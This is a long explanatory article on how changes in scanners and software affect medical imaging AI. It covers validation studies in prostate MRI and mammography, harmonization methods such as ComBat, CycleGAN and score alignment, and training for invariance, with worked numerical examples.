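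The researchers trained models on 1,288 patients from several centers, all measured with the old software. These research models used a few numbers, such as the patient's age and the measured speeds, rather than the images. The researchers tested them on 385 patients at another center, where doctors measured each lump with both versions of the software. This kind of paired rescan of living patients is easier with ultrasound because it involves no X-rays.

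| Model | AUC, old software | AUC, new software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS (a curve made of straight segments) | 0.894 | 0.847 |

The same upgrade improved two models and harmed a third, though the evidence of harm is weaker (p = 0.045) than the evidence of improvement (p < 0.001 for both). A fourth model was poorly calibrated, and the researchers did not compare its performance on the two versions.

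The average speed in the test group rose by about 60%, from roughly 3 to 5 meters per second. Even a change this large need not harm a model trained on the old measurements. The training group's average was about 4 meters per second, so the test group's new average was no further from it than the old one. The two groups of patients already differed before the upgrade. If the new software also separates benign from malignant lumps better, as its developers intended, a simple model can benefit without retraining.

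The researchers also calculated the net benefit of acting on each model's predictions. If doctors biopsy every patient whose predicted risk is above *p*, then:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × p / (1 − p)) / number of patients

When the risk threshold for biopsy, *p*, is 20%, net benefit counts one unnecessary biopsy a quarter as much as one cancer found. Unlike the AUC, net benefit depends on the predicted probabilities themselves. The XGBoost model had a higher net benefit with the new software for values of *p* between 14% and 71%, and the logistic regression model for most values between 19% and 89%. At lower values, the new software did not give either model an advantage. A clinic that performs a biopsy whenever the risk exceeds 10% might therefore gain nothing from the upgrade, despite the higher AUCs.

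### Prostate MRI at many hospitals

In October 2026, the journal *Radiology* published SCARLET-1, one of the largest tests so far of an AI system for finding prostate cancer on MRI. Hall (2026) reports the results in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*. Anindo Saha of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and colleagues trained a system called PI-CAI-2B on more than 18,000 scans, then tested it on three outside groups of men.

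| Group | Men | Setting | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 476 | Diagnosis | 0.86 |
| STHLM3-MRI | 1,108 | Screening | 0.89 |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | 390 | Screening | 0.84 |

The AUCs were similar, but using the system would have had different consequences in the two screening groups. At the chosen threshold, sensitivity was 73–76% and specificity was 88–90%. In STHLM3-MRI, the system found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists, but it would have more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, it found a similar number of cancers and would have reduced unnecessary biopsies by more than 19%.

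These comparisons depend on the radiologists as well as the AI. If one group of radiologists recommended biopsies more readily than the other, the same AI would seem cautious compared with the first group and aggressive compared with the second. The contrast therefore doesn't show that the scanners changed the system's scores, though it does show that a hospital can't predict the effect of adopting the system from a published AUC and threshold alone.

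Van den Elsen (2026), in *AI spoort prostaatkanker op met wisselend resultaat*, reports that results also varied widely between hospitals, with the system doing very well at 32% of them, about average at 40% and less well at 28%. Henkjan Huisman, who led the research, said the role AI can play depends on a hospital's expertise, its patients and the quality of its images. Image quality partly reflects the scanner and its settings, but neither Hall nor van den Elsen gives results by scanner or image quality. If the percentages refer to the three outside groups, which came from 20 cities and averaged about 100 men per city, chance would have made some hospitals look better or worse than others.

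Differences between patients alone can lower accuracy. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of prostate MRI software on 600 patients. The overall AUC was 0.813, but it was significantly lower for men on active surveillance, whose doctors monitor a known cancer instead of treating it immediately. A hospital with many such patients could therefore get worse results than one with fewer, even if their scanners are identical.

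Saha and colleagues recommend that hospitals validate such systems locally and keep monitoring them. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026) describes a further planned study of PI-CAI-2B, in which researchers will leave the system's parameters unchanged but use separate validation data to recalibrate its probabilities and set its thresholds.

### What reviews of these tests record

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies published between 2019 and 2025, 24 of which tested a system on data independent of its development. It pooled the AUCs from 14 studies, which covered 1.2 million examinations. The average AUC was 0.890, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.731 to 0.960. This interval estimates where a new study's result would probably fall, so it is a better guide for a hospital than the margin of error around the average.

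The review examines possible reasons why results varied, but it does not count how often a system did worse than in its developer's own tests. Neither the year of publication nor the way researchers selected the women explained the variation. Results differed more by region. Four European studies had an average AUC of 0.928 with almost no variation beyond chance, while six from outside Europe and North America averaged 0.840. Ciurescu and colleagues warn against reading this as an effect of geography, because the studies also differed in products, product versions and screening systems.

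The Scottish AUC of 0.95 would have matched the highest in the review, but the product would have recalled almost half of the women at its preset threshold.

Specificity at the chosen threshold also varied widely. Across nine studies, it averaged 92.4%, with a standard deviation between studies of 0.93 in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If the log odds are normally distributed, about 95% of screening programs would have a specificity between about 66% and 99% (2.50 ± 1.96 × 0.93 in log odds, where 2.50 corresponds to 92.4%).

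Equipment is only one possible reason for such a wide range. The nine studies also used thresholds set in different ways. Three used a threshold that matched the specificity of a human reader, and four used the vendor's recommendation or a cutoff built into the model. The other two used the threshold that worked best on their test data, which makes a product look better than it would in use.

Several programs in the review did well with AI. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, did 44% fewer readings and did not have significantly more false alarms. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of two radiologists with AI did not reduce the number of cancers found by more than the allowed margin. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094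 women at 12 sites, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI. The radiologists chose whether to use AI, so PRAIM's results are less certain than those of a randomized trial.

These results are good evidence that AI can work in real screening programs, with all the equipment those programs had at the time. But they are averages over many machines and months, and radiologists still took part in most decisions, so they do not rule out a problem after an upgrade to some of the machines.

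Many evaluations have also covered a narrow range of equipment. Sharma, Ng and colleagues note that most earlier large studies of mammography AI used images from one or two manufacturers. In one of those studies, more than 95% of the images came from a single manufacturer. For prostate MRI, *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (Giganti and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 14 of 17 studies used data from one hospital and one manufacturer.

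Details of the equipment also get lost when researchers summarize such studies. Ciurescu and colleagues found that 21 of the 26 studies named the AI system and its version. Their data collection form had fields for both, but none for the mammography machine or its software. They therefore could not count how many studies reported the equipment or test whether it explained the variation in accuracy. A hospital also can't use the review to check whether anyone has tested a product on its own machines.

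## Can images, features or scores from different machines be made alike?

Setting new thresholds, as Kheiron did in Scotland, can mean waiting many months for confirmed diagnoses. Harmonization methods are meant to avoid this wait by transforming images, features or scores so that they are comparable across machines, usually without needing new diagnoses.

Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour (2025), in *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, write the measurement of person *i* at site *j* as:

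xᵢⱼ = f(bᵢ, sⱼ) + εᵢⱼ

Here *b* is the person's biology, *s* is the site's equipment and settings, and *ε* is random noise. A good method removes the influence of *s* and keeps that of *b*. But software receives only *x*, so every method depends on an assumption about which differences come from the machine. If that assumption is wrong, the method can erase signs of disease or create false ones.

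Hospitals could instead acquire their images in a more similar way. MRI manufacturers implement the same nominal settings differently, but open-source tools such as Pulseq run the same sequence of radio pulses on different manufacturers' scanners. Yang and colleagues describe a test on two scanners, using a type of MRI that tracks the movement of water in tissue. Agreement between the scanners was 2.5 times better for a phantom, and the error between them fell by 35–50% in human brains. Nobody has yet validated such tools on a large scale, and an AI developer can't make a hospital use them. The methods below work on images that the hospital has already made.

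### Rescaling the pixel values

The simplest methods apply a fixed formula to each image. Two common ones are:

min–max scaling: x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

z-score normalization: x′ = (x − mean) / standard deviation

If one machine stores every pixel as twice the value another machine would give it, plus 100, either formula removes the difference. Min–max scaling is more easily distorted, because a single bright metal marker can set the maximum and squeeze all the tissue values into a narrow range. *Adaptive Normalization Enhances the Generalization of Deep Learning Model* (Singthongchai and Wangkhamhan, 2026) compared both formulas with a third procedure, which crops each X-ray using percentiles and then standardizes the histogram, the count of pixels at each brightness. Across four public chest X-ray datasets and three network designs, the third procedure generally gave better accuracy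 and F1 scores.

A manufacturer's processing may also change the brightness scale nonlinearly. Suppose brightness in each image runs from 0 to 1, and machine B stores the square of the value that machine A would store. Tissue at 0.5 on machine A is then at 0.25 on machine B. Min–max scaling doesn't remove this difference, because both images already run from 0 to 1.

Histogram matching can correct nonlinear differences in pixel values between machines. The software replaces each pixel value with the value at the same percentile of a reference image. This assumes that every chest X-ray should contain the same mix of dark and bright pixels. Pneumonia turns dark areas of lung white, so matching a sick patient's X-ray to a healthy reference would darken some of the white areas that show the disease. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear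 Image Dynamics Correction*, instead adjust the exposure with a polynomial curve, fitted with the help of a network trained to distinguish the sources of the images. Such a curve is easier to inspect than a large network's changes to an image.

Standardization can also cover which parts of a scan the model receives. *Taming Domain Shift in Multi-source CT-Scan Classification via Input-Space Standardization* (Lee, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method used on chest CT scans from four hospitals. Software finds the lungs, crops the scan to them and selects eight slices at fixed percentiles of the lung tissue, so that scans with 50 and 300 slices give the model similar input. The method needs no record of which hospital made the scan.

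The researchers then measured the distance between the hospitals' average features for patients with the same diagnosis. They report a 75% reduction, but this compares the full procedure with cropping alone, which had increased the distance. Compared with no standardization, the distance fell by 18% for COVID-19 patients (from 1.06 to 0.87) and by 62% for the other patients (from 1.33 to 0.51).

### Stain normalization

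Laboratories stain most tissue slides with hematoxylin, which colors cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colors most other tissue pink. Stain normalization tries to separate the two dyes and redraw the slide in standard colors. The software first converts brightness into optical density:

optical density = −log₁₀(light that passes through / light that enters)

Optical density is useful because it is proportional to the amount of dye. A pixel that lets 10% of the light through has a density of 1. Half as much dye gives a density of 0.5 and lets about 32% through. The software estimates the color of each dye on the slide, calculates how much of each dye every pixel contains, and rebuilds the image with the dye colors of a reference slide.

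This preserves the shapes of cells because it does not change where the dyes lie. It does not correct focus or compression. Some versions also scale the total amount of each dye to match the reference. That can remove a real difference, since a tumor packed with nuclei takes up more hematoxylin.

The correction is also incomplete, since the network in Howard's study could still identify the hospital after color standardization. Developers still use the technique with new foundation models. *DeepLNM*, for example, which predicts whether colorectal cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, applies a well-known version of it before passing the slides to the encoder UNI2.

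### Translation by generative networks

Generative networks can change sharpness, noise and texture as well as color. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator transforms images and a discriminator learns to distinguish the results from real images made by the target machine. Both improve during training until the discriminator can no longer reliably tell them apart.

The best training data are paired images. CT scanners can supply them from a single scan, because software can reconstruct the same raw measurements with two different kernels, the filters that set the balance between sharpness and noise. *Multipath cycleGAN for harmonization of paired and unpaired low-dose lung computed tomography* (Krishnan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that can learn from both these pairs and unpaired scans.

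For most machines there are no pairs. CycleGAN, a widely used design, trains on unpaired images by adding a second generator that translates back. If f translates image *a* to the new machine's style and g reverses the translation, training penalizes the difference between the original and the round trip:

|g(f(a)) − a|

Training a generator to make images look as if they came from another machine does not separate differences between machines from differences between patients. If the target machine's images contain fewer tumors, the generator can make its output more convincing by removing tumors. A round-trip penalty for failing to recover the original image may not prevent this, because the generator can hide faint traces in its output that let a second generator, which converts the image back, restore the tumor.

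Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, used synthetic brain scans to show that image translation can add or remove tumors. They trained CycleGAN to turn one type of MRI image into another. Half of the original training images always had tumors, but the share of target images with tumors ranged from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. They then translated 300 new images, about half of them with tumors, and used a separate classifier to look for tumors in the results. The higher the share of tumors in the target set, the more tumors the classifier found. CycleGAN removed tumors from sick patients' images when no target images had them, and added tumors to healthy brains when all target images did.

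The classifier was only 80% accurate, and Cohen and colleagues chose extreme proportions to make the effect visible. They also tested a network that learned from paired images by minimizing the error in each pixel, without a discriminator. This network was the most stable, but it failed to reproduce tumors when its training data contained none. They recommended that doctors not interpret translated images directly, but did not object to using them as extra training data.

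Real collections can have the same imbalance. If a hospital scans mostly cancer patients on an old machine and mostly healthy people on a new one, a network that learns to translate images between the two machines could treat tumors as part of how the old machine's images look.

### A new network for chest X-rays

HINT-Net, a network published in *Scientific Reports*, is designed to change an X-ray's intensity while keeping the anatomy. Yesil (2026) describes its design in *AI normalization tool restores cross-scanner X-ray accuracy*. A single generator receives a code for the target style, so developers don't need a separate network for each pair of machines. Another component learns how much to correct each pixel.

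The researchers first altered the intensities of NIH chest X-rays, so they knew what the corrected images should look like. HINT-Net's output scored above 0.98 on structural similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical images. They then used two real collections of tuberculosis X-rays, from Shenzhen in China and Montgomery County in the United States. Harmonization raised the AUC for detecting tuberculosis from 0.64 to 0.91 with one classifier and from 0.78 to 0.97 with another.

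The gains are large, but the two collections differ in their patients as well as their machines. No patient had an X-ray in both places, so the researchers could not check whether a translated image matched what the other machine would have produced. Yesil warns that the correction might smooth out subtle lesions. The AUC for tuberculosis could be high even if the correction had erased a small lung nodule.

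Simulation is another way to get a correct answer for every training image. In *Virtual Imaging-Guided Harmonization of Chest X-rays Using a Generative Adversarial Neural Network* (2026), Zarei, Abadi and colleagues trained a network entirely on simulated X-rays. It learned to turn each one into a noise-free, unprocessed version, which the simulator could supply exactly. They then tested it on simulated images, a physical phantom and clinical X-rays. A simulator can also imitate settings that no hospital has used yet, but not a manufacturer's future processing if nobody outside the company knows what it will be.

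### Separating anatomy from contrast in MRI

Many recent MRI methods train a network to represent anatomy separately from contrast, then combine one person's anatomy with another scanner's contrast. HACA3, an established method of this kind, uses three encoders to extract anatomy, contrast and image quality. *Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement* (2025) tested it on traveling subjects, people scanned on several machines within a short time. HACA3 preserved their anatomy but got the contrast wrong, because its training data had not included those scanners. A different method, trained on a wider variety of intensities, did significantly better.

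Hays, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners*, have since trained an enhanced version, HACA3+, on images from 996 people and 132 scanners, about six times as many scanners as before. If part of the head is missing from every image of a patient, HACA3+ leaves it blank instead of filling it in. The training images came from healthy people and patients with multiple sclerosis or mild brain injuries, so a brain tumor could still be unlike anything in them.

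This design can handle far more machines than CycleGAN. A method that learns one pair of scanners at a time needs a separate model for each pair, which means 45 models for ten scanners. Akshay Chaudhari of Stanford University told a radiology congress in 2026 that CycleGAN and diffusion models, another type of image generator, work for two scanner groups but not for five or ten (AuntMinnieEurope, *Making data speak the same language*). Training can also use few people. *A Target-Free Harmonization Method for MRI* (2026) used one person per group of source scanners, and its output for traveling subjects took on another scanner's style while keeping their anatomy.

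Newer studies also check whether harmonization preserves biological signals. *Unified Multi-Site Multi-Sequence Brain MRI Harmonization Enriched by Biomedical Semantic Style* (2026) used 757 scans from 58 sites to test whether gray matter still shrank with age after harmonization. The correlation between gray matter and age weakened slightly, but not significantly. A test of this size can miss a modest loss. If the original correlation were 0.60, the usual test for comparing two independent groups of 757 people would not reliably detect a fall to 0.54.

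Age affects the whole brain, so harmonization that preserves its effect may still erase a small lesion. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) tested this more directly with brain tumors and white matter lesions (small areas of damage deep in the brain) and found that harmonization preserved both, even in scans made with unfamiliar settings. Yang and colleagues conclude from their review that current methods can remove differences between sites, but that researchers still need better evidence that these methods preserve biological information.

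### ComBat: adjusting features

Some analyses use features taken from the image, such as the volume of a brain region or the texture of a tumor. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the radiologist Merel Huisman told the same congress that up to 7% of patients move to a different risk category depending on the scanner's manufacturer.

ComBat is the standard method for adjusting such features. Geneticists developed it to compare measurements from different laboratory batches. For each feature, it uses this model:

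measurement = mean + covariate effects + scanner offset + scanner scale × noise

Covariates are known characteristics such as age, sex or diagnosis. In symbols, y = α + Xβ + γ + δε. The software works in four steps:

1. It fits a regression to all the data to estimate the mean α, the covariate effects β and the typical spread σ around them.
2. It subtracts the mean and covariate effects from each measurement and divides by σ. For each scanner, the average of what remains estimates the offset γ, and its standard deviation estimates the scale δ.
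3. It shrinks these estimates toward the scanner's typical values across all features, so that a few unusual scans don't cause a large correction.
4. It subtracts the offset, divides by the scale, multiplies by σ, and adds the mean and covariate effects back.

Here is an example with one texture feature. Two scanners each image many healthy people and equally many patients.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
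|---|---|---|
| Average in healthy people | 100 | 140 |
| Average in patients | 120 | 160 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 7 | 17 |

On both scanners, disease raises the feature by 20, and scanner B reads 40 higher than scanner A. Healthy people average 120 across the two scanners, so the offset is −20 for scanner A and +20 for scanner B. The typical spread is √((7² + 17²) / 2) = 13.

Now take two patients who are each one standard deviation above the patient average on their scanner. Their readings are 127 on A and 177 on B. With this much data the shrinkage is negligible, so ComBat corrects the readings as follows:

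scanner A: (127 − 140 + 20) × 13/7 + 140 = 153

scanner B: (177 − 140 − 20) × 13/17 + 140 = 153

The 140 is the average for healthy people plus the effect of disease. The two patients now have the same value, and disease still raises the feature by 20.

Shrinkage matters more when a scanner has supplied few images. Measured in units of σ, suppose one feature's offset is estimated at 1.5 and the average offset across the scanner's features is 0.5. The corrected estimate is:

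γ* = w × 1.5 + (1 − w) × 0.5, where w = nτ² / (nτ² + δ²)

Here *n* is the number of scans, τ² is the variance of offsets between features, and δ² is the variance of the noise. With τ² = 0.25 and δ² = 1, four scans give w = 0.5 and an offset of 1.0, while 36 scans give w = 0.9 and an offset of 1.4. AuntMinnieEurope reports that experts at the congress said ComBat typically needs a few dozen samples per site.

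### When all the patients are on one scanner

Suppose instead that scanner A images only healthy people and scanner B images only patients. The averages are 100 and 160, and many combinations of scanner and disease effects fit them equally well.

| Effect of disease | Effect of scanner B | Total difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 0 | 60 | 60 |

The collinearity described earlier prevents ComBat from identifying the true row. If the analyst leaves diagnosis out of the covariates, ComBat treats all 60 points as a scanner effect and removes the disease effect too. If the analyst includes diagnosis, the regression has no unique solution. An analyst who then attributed the whole difference to disease would leave the scanner's 40 points in the data, where a model could use them as a shortcut. Scanning even a few people on both machines would supply the missing information.

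A partial imbalance can also make ComBat remove some of the difference between patients and healthy people. If patients make up a quarter of scanner A's images and three-quarters of scanner B's, the overall averages are 105 and 155. Without diagnosis as a covariate, ComBat removes a difference of 50 instead of 40. The average difference between patients and healthy people then falls from 20 to 15, even before any scale adjustment.

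Including diagnosis corrects this in a research study, where the diagnoses are known. It doesn't work for a new patient whose disease the model is supposed to detect. In the first example, ComBat would change a reading of 150 on scanner B to about 128 if the label is "healthy" and to about 132 if it is "patient", so it would be using the diagnosis to move the feature toward the right answer.

This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test data helps to produce the test result. A milder form occurs when researchers use unlabeled test images to estimate a scanner's offset and scale. The result may still be a fair estimate of performance at a hospital that will collect a similar batch before using the model, but not for the first patient on a new scanner. Researchers can avoid both forms by fixing the mean, covariate effects and spread using training data, estimating the new scanner's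 offset and scale from a separate unlabeled batch, and testing on other patients. Because that batch has no labels, its mix of patients must be similar to that of the training data, or researchers need another way to account for the difference.

### How much did ComBat help?

In *Mitigating MRI Domain Shift in Sex Classification*, Sharifian, Azimi and colleagues (2025) tried ComBat on brain scans from two public collections, IXI and OASIS3. They trained a network to identify a person's sex and treated each of about two million pixel values as a feature. The network trained on IXI had a balanced accuracy of 0.96 on new IXI scans but 0.50 on OASIS3, the same as guessing. ComBat raised the OASIS3 score to 0.61.

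The researchers applied ComBat to the combined collections, including the test scans, so even this modest gain depended on having test images in advance. They also intended to preserve sex differences, and if they did so by entering sex as a covariate for the test scans, the labels leaked too. The collections differ in their participants as well as their scanners. IXI has healthy volunteers from three London hospitals, while OASIS3 has older adults, some with Alzheimer's disease. Without suitable covariates, ComBat would treat differences in age and disease as differences between scanners.

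In the other direction, from OASIS3 to IXI, ComBat raised the AUC from 0.583 to 0.855 but balanced accuracy only from 0.583 to 0.625. The model could now rank people fairly well, but its threshold was still wrong.

Hays and colleagues cite two independent comparisons in which HACA3 did better than ComBat on brain MRI. In one of them, the benefit of harmonization varied substantially between scanners and types of scan.

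### Calibration from a single slide

ComBat needs a batch of images because it cannot estimate a scanner's average offset from one patient's scan. A pathology slide, however, contains many regions, and some can serve as controls for the others. Hou and Huang's SlideRuler method (October 2026) uses this idea to correct the features that a pathology encoder computes.

To correct one region of a slide from a new scanner, the software matches nine other regions of the same slide, the controls, to similar tissue in stored images from a reference scanner. If the controls typically score 2 points higher than their matches on some feature, the new scanner has probably added about 2 points to the first region as well. The matching excludes the features that vary most between scanners, so that scanner differences don't distort the choice of matches. Because a scanner can affect different tissues differently,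 the software also learns from paired rescans how the shift in the controls relates to the shift in the region being corrected.

Hou and Huang tested SlideRuler on the SCORPION slides with two encoders. They measured how far each region's features were from those of the same region on the reference scanner.

| Encoder | Reduction in distance, scanner included in training | Reduction, scanner left out of training |
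|---|---|---|
| Prost40M | 38.5% | 25.6% |
| DistillPath | 21.1% | 16.3% |

SlideRuler still helped on scanners that were entirely new to it, but less (last column). Over 90% of the improvement remained when the researchers replaced the nine controls with regions from other slides on the same scanner, so most of the benefit did not come from the slide itself. With Prost40M, a simpler regression method that used no controls came closer to the reference than SlideRuler did, but on new scanners it moved 20% of regions noticeably further from the reference, compared with 3% for SlideRuler.

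The study did not test whether diagnoses became more consistent. Features can move closer together because the method has removed biological information, and Hou and Huang acknowledge that their estimate of the scanner's effect may include some of that information. Suitable controls can also be hard to find. In prostate biopsies, they wanted at least 16 areas of healthy gland and 16 of supporting tissue per scan, but only 58 of 105 scans had enough, even with dense sampling.

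### Aligning the scores

If the model still ranks patients well on a new scanner, it may be enough to correct the scores. Roschewitz and colleagues, several of whom worked for Kheiron, developed a method called Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA). It is histogram matching applied to the model's scores instead of to pixels:

1. Collect scores from a reference scanner and from the new scanner, and calculate the percentile of each score within its own group.
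2. Fit a curve made of straight segments that links equal percentiles.
3. Use the curve to convert every later score from the new scanner.

If the 90th percentile of scores is 0.30 on the reference scanner and 0.45 on the new one, a score of 0.45 from the new scanner becomes 0.30. This conversion doesn't use any diagnoses, and the hospital can then keep the original threshold.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained a breast cancer model and set its threshold on images from scanner A, a Hologic machine, so that sensitivity equaled specificity. They then applied it to images from three other manufacturers' machines and measured its performance with Youden's index. This index is sensitivity + specificity − 1, so it is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

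| Scanner | Manufacturer | Youden's index before UPA | After UPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | IMS Giotto | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| C | Siemens | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| D | GE | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Youden's index more than doubled on scanner B and hardly changed on C and D. But the balance between sensitivity and specificity had also shifted on C and D, and UPA largely restored it. The index can stay the same when this balance shifts. For example, it is 0.6 when sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 90%, and also when both are 80%.

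Mammograms from about 250 women taken on the new scanner were enough for good results, and a busy screening unit can collect that many in a week. The researchers also simulated an update that sharpened the images. They refitted UPA every week using the previous two weeks' images, and the balance soon recovered. With this rolling window, the correction is based entirely on old images in the first week after an update, and on a mixture of old and new images in the second. A hospital could avoid this by starting a new window whenever the software version in the image header changes.

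A simpler option is to move the threshold. If the old threshold flagged 10% of women, the hospital can choose a new one that also flags 10%. Since UPA never changes the order of the scores, it flags the same women as this method would. But UPA also corrects the scores, which matters if doctors read them as probabilities. In one comparison, the average calibration error was 0.13 on the reference scanner and 0.29 on the new one, and UPA reduced the new scanner's error to 0.14. UPA can't make the new scanner's scores much better calibrated than the reference scores were.

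### What happens if the new site has more disease

UPA assumes that the disease is about equally common at both sites. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients when it isn't. The model is the one from the earlier example, which flags 10% of healthy people and 85% of people with cancer. At the reference site, 10% of patients have cancer. The new site is a specialist clinic where 30% do, and its scanner has no effect on the scores.

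| | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | Healthy people flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference site | 85 | 15 | 90 | 175 |
| New site without UPA | 254 | 46 | 70 | 324 |
| New site with UPA | 165 | 135 | 10 | 175 |

The clinic's scores are higher because more of its patients are sick. UPA treats the increase as a scanner effect and lowers the scores until the model flags 175 patients again. Sensitivity falls from 85% to 55%, and the clinic misses 89 more cancers than it would have without the correction.

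The error is much smaller in screening, where cancer is rare. If prevalence rose from 1% to 2%, sensitivity would fall from about 85% to 84% by the same calculation. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear. If the new prevalence is known, they suggest resampling the reference cases to match it.

UPA also can't repair a loss of ranking ability, because it leaves the AUC unchanged. It could even make such a loss harder to notice. If a faulty detector hides small tumors and lowers the scores, UPA will raise the scores until the usual share of women is flagged. The recall rate will look normal, but the model will recall more women without cancer and miss more women who have it.

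### Which methods are ready for the first image?

A correction built into a product before release must work on the first image from an unfamiliar machine, which several of these methods can't do.

| Method | What it needs from the new machine | Can it correct the first image? |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max scaling, z-scores, cropping | The image itself | Yes |
| Stain normalization | The slide itself | Yes |
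| CycleGAN | A training set of images | No |
| HACA3+ | The patient's images | Yes, but less reliably if the scanner differs from those in training |
| ComBat | Typically a few dozen scans | No |
| SlideRuler | Other regions of the same slide | Yes, if the slide has enough suitable tissue |
| UPA or a new threshold based on the share flagged | About 250 cases in the mammography tests | No |

Methods that can correct a new machine's first image rely on what developers learned from other machines, so their accuracy on the new one is uncertain. HACA3, for example, made contrast errors on unfamiliar scanners. UPA measures the new machine's effect on the scores directly, but only after the machine has been in use. A screening service could cover this delay by having two radiologists read the first week's mammograms as usual while the AI scores them in the background.

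## Can a model be trained to ignore the equipment?

Developers can also try to make the model itself tolerant of different equipment before release, so that it needs no batch of images from a new machine. The aim is for the model's output *f* to be the same whichever acquisition pipeline produced the image:

f(g₁(s)) = f(g₂(s)) for every scene s

Giving every image the same score would satisfy this equation, so training has to reward accuracy as well. Training covers only the pipelines that the developer can imitate or has images from. A model can learn to ignore the differences between those pipelines and still fail on a new machine, and many published tests include only machines from the training data.

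### Varying the training images

The simplest approach is augmentation, in which software randomly changes each training image, such as by blurring it or shifting its colors, and keeps the label. The model in the earlier example learned to separate healthy tissue, with an edge strength of 2, from tumors, with an edge strength of 6, and failed on a machine that halved both numbers. If the developer instead trained it on copies that kept 50% to 100% of the original edge strength, healthy tissue would range from 1 to 2 and tumors from 3 to 6, so a threshold of 2.5 would separate them across the whole range.

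This model would still fail on a machine that keeps only 40% of the edge strength, because tumors would measure 2.4. If the range is widened to include 25%, tumors measure as little as 1.5 and overlap with healthy tissue, so the model loses accuracy unless it can use some other sign of disease.

Augmentation exposes a model to different versions of an image but does not directly require the same answer for each. Ryu and colleagues added this requirement in a method called SimCons. During training, the model processes both the original image and an altered copy, and minimizes:

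total loss = error on the task + λ × difference between the two outputs

The table shows how far tissue outlines overlapped between scanners in the test described earlier, with the basic model in the first row.

| Training method | Average overlap | Worst pair of scanners |
|---|---|---|
| No style changes | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random brightness, contrast and color | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| The same, with SimCons | 0.90 | 0.84 |
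| Coarse color and brightness patterns borrowed from other images | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| The same, with SimCons | 0.90 | 0.85 |

SimCons needs no rescans, and it slightly improved accuracy on the original task. But accuracy began to fall when λ was above 0.3. A model can reduce the second term by giving trivial answers that never change, and a large λ rewards this.

Billot, Greve and colleagues (2023) took randomization much further in *SynthSeg*, a network that outlines brain structures. They trained it entirely on synthetic scans. Their software bends a map of a brain's structures into a new shape, gives each structure a random brightness, and adds random blur, noise and uneven shading. Fluid may be white in one image and gray in the next, and many of the images look like no real scan. The network can't rely on any particular contrast, so it has to use shape and position. Without retraining,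 it worked on real scans of six types, including CT, and at ten resolutions.

This approach suits anatomy because the map supplies the correct answer and each structure has a typical shape and place. It is less suitable when brightness is itself the evidence. If training randomizes the difference in brightness between a faint lesion and its surroundings, the network can't learn what that difference means.

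### Penalizing features that reveal the machine

Adversarial training uses real images from several machines, along with a record of which machine made each one. One part of the network computes features, a second predicts the diagnosis, and a third tries to identify the machine from the features. The third part learns to do this as well as it can, while the first part learns features that minimize:

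error in the diagnosis − λ × error in identifying the machine

Because of the minus sign, training favors features that make the machine hard to identify. *Domain Adversarial RetinaNet as a Reference Algorithm* (2021) used this method to detect dividing cells in tumors. It improved accuracy mainly on scanners absent from the training data and made little difference on the others. The detector served as a reference in a competition, where four of the 17 entries beat it. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Zhang (2026) applied the method to a small adapter on top of a frozen encoder. Hospitals became much harder to identify from the features, and disease classification stayed as accurate or improved.

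Even if the third part of the network fails to identify the machine, a trace of the machine may remain. A more powerful classifier might detect it, and the part that predicts the diagnosis might too.

### Why perfect invariance can force errors

Suppose two scanners each image 1,000 patients, and 10% of those on scanner A and 40% of those on scanner B are sick. If adversarial training succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution on both scanners. Any classifier that uses only these features must then flag the same share of patients on each. Here it flags 25%:

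| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients flagged | 250 | 250 |
| Fewest possible errors | 150 false alarms | 150 missed patients |

Flagging any share between 10% and 40% gives at least 300 errors in total, and any other share gives more. In general, the two error rates must add up to at least the difference in disease rates, which is 30 percentage points here. A perfect classifier would flag 100 patients on one scanner and 400 on the other, so its answers would partly reveal which scanner was used. Adversarial training penalizes that difference even though it reflects the real disease rates.

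Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) proved a more general bound in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, which also covers features that are only partly invariant:

ε_A + ε_B ≥ ½ × (d_Y − d_Z)², whenever d_Y ≥ d_Z

Here ε_A and ε_B are the error rates on the two scanners. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap, measures how much the scanners differ in their disease rates (d_Y) and in their features (d_Z). For two disease rates *p* and *q*, its square is:

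d_Y² = H((p + q) / 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) / 2, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

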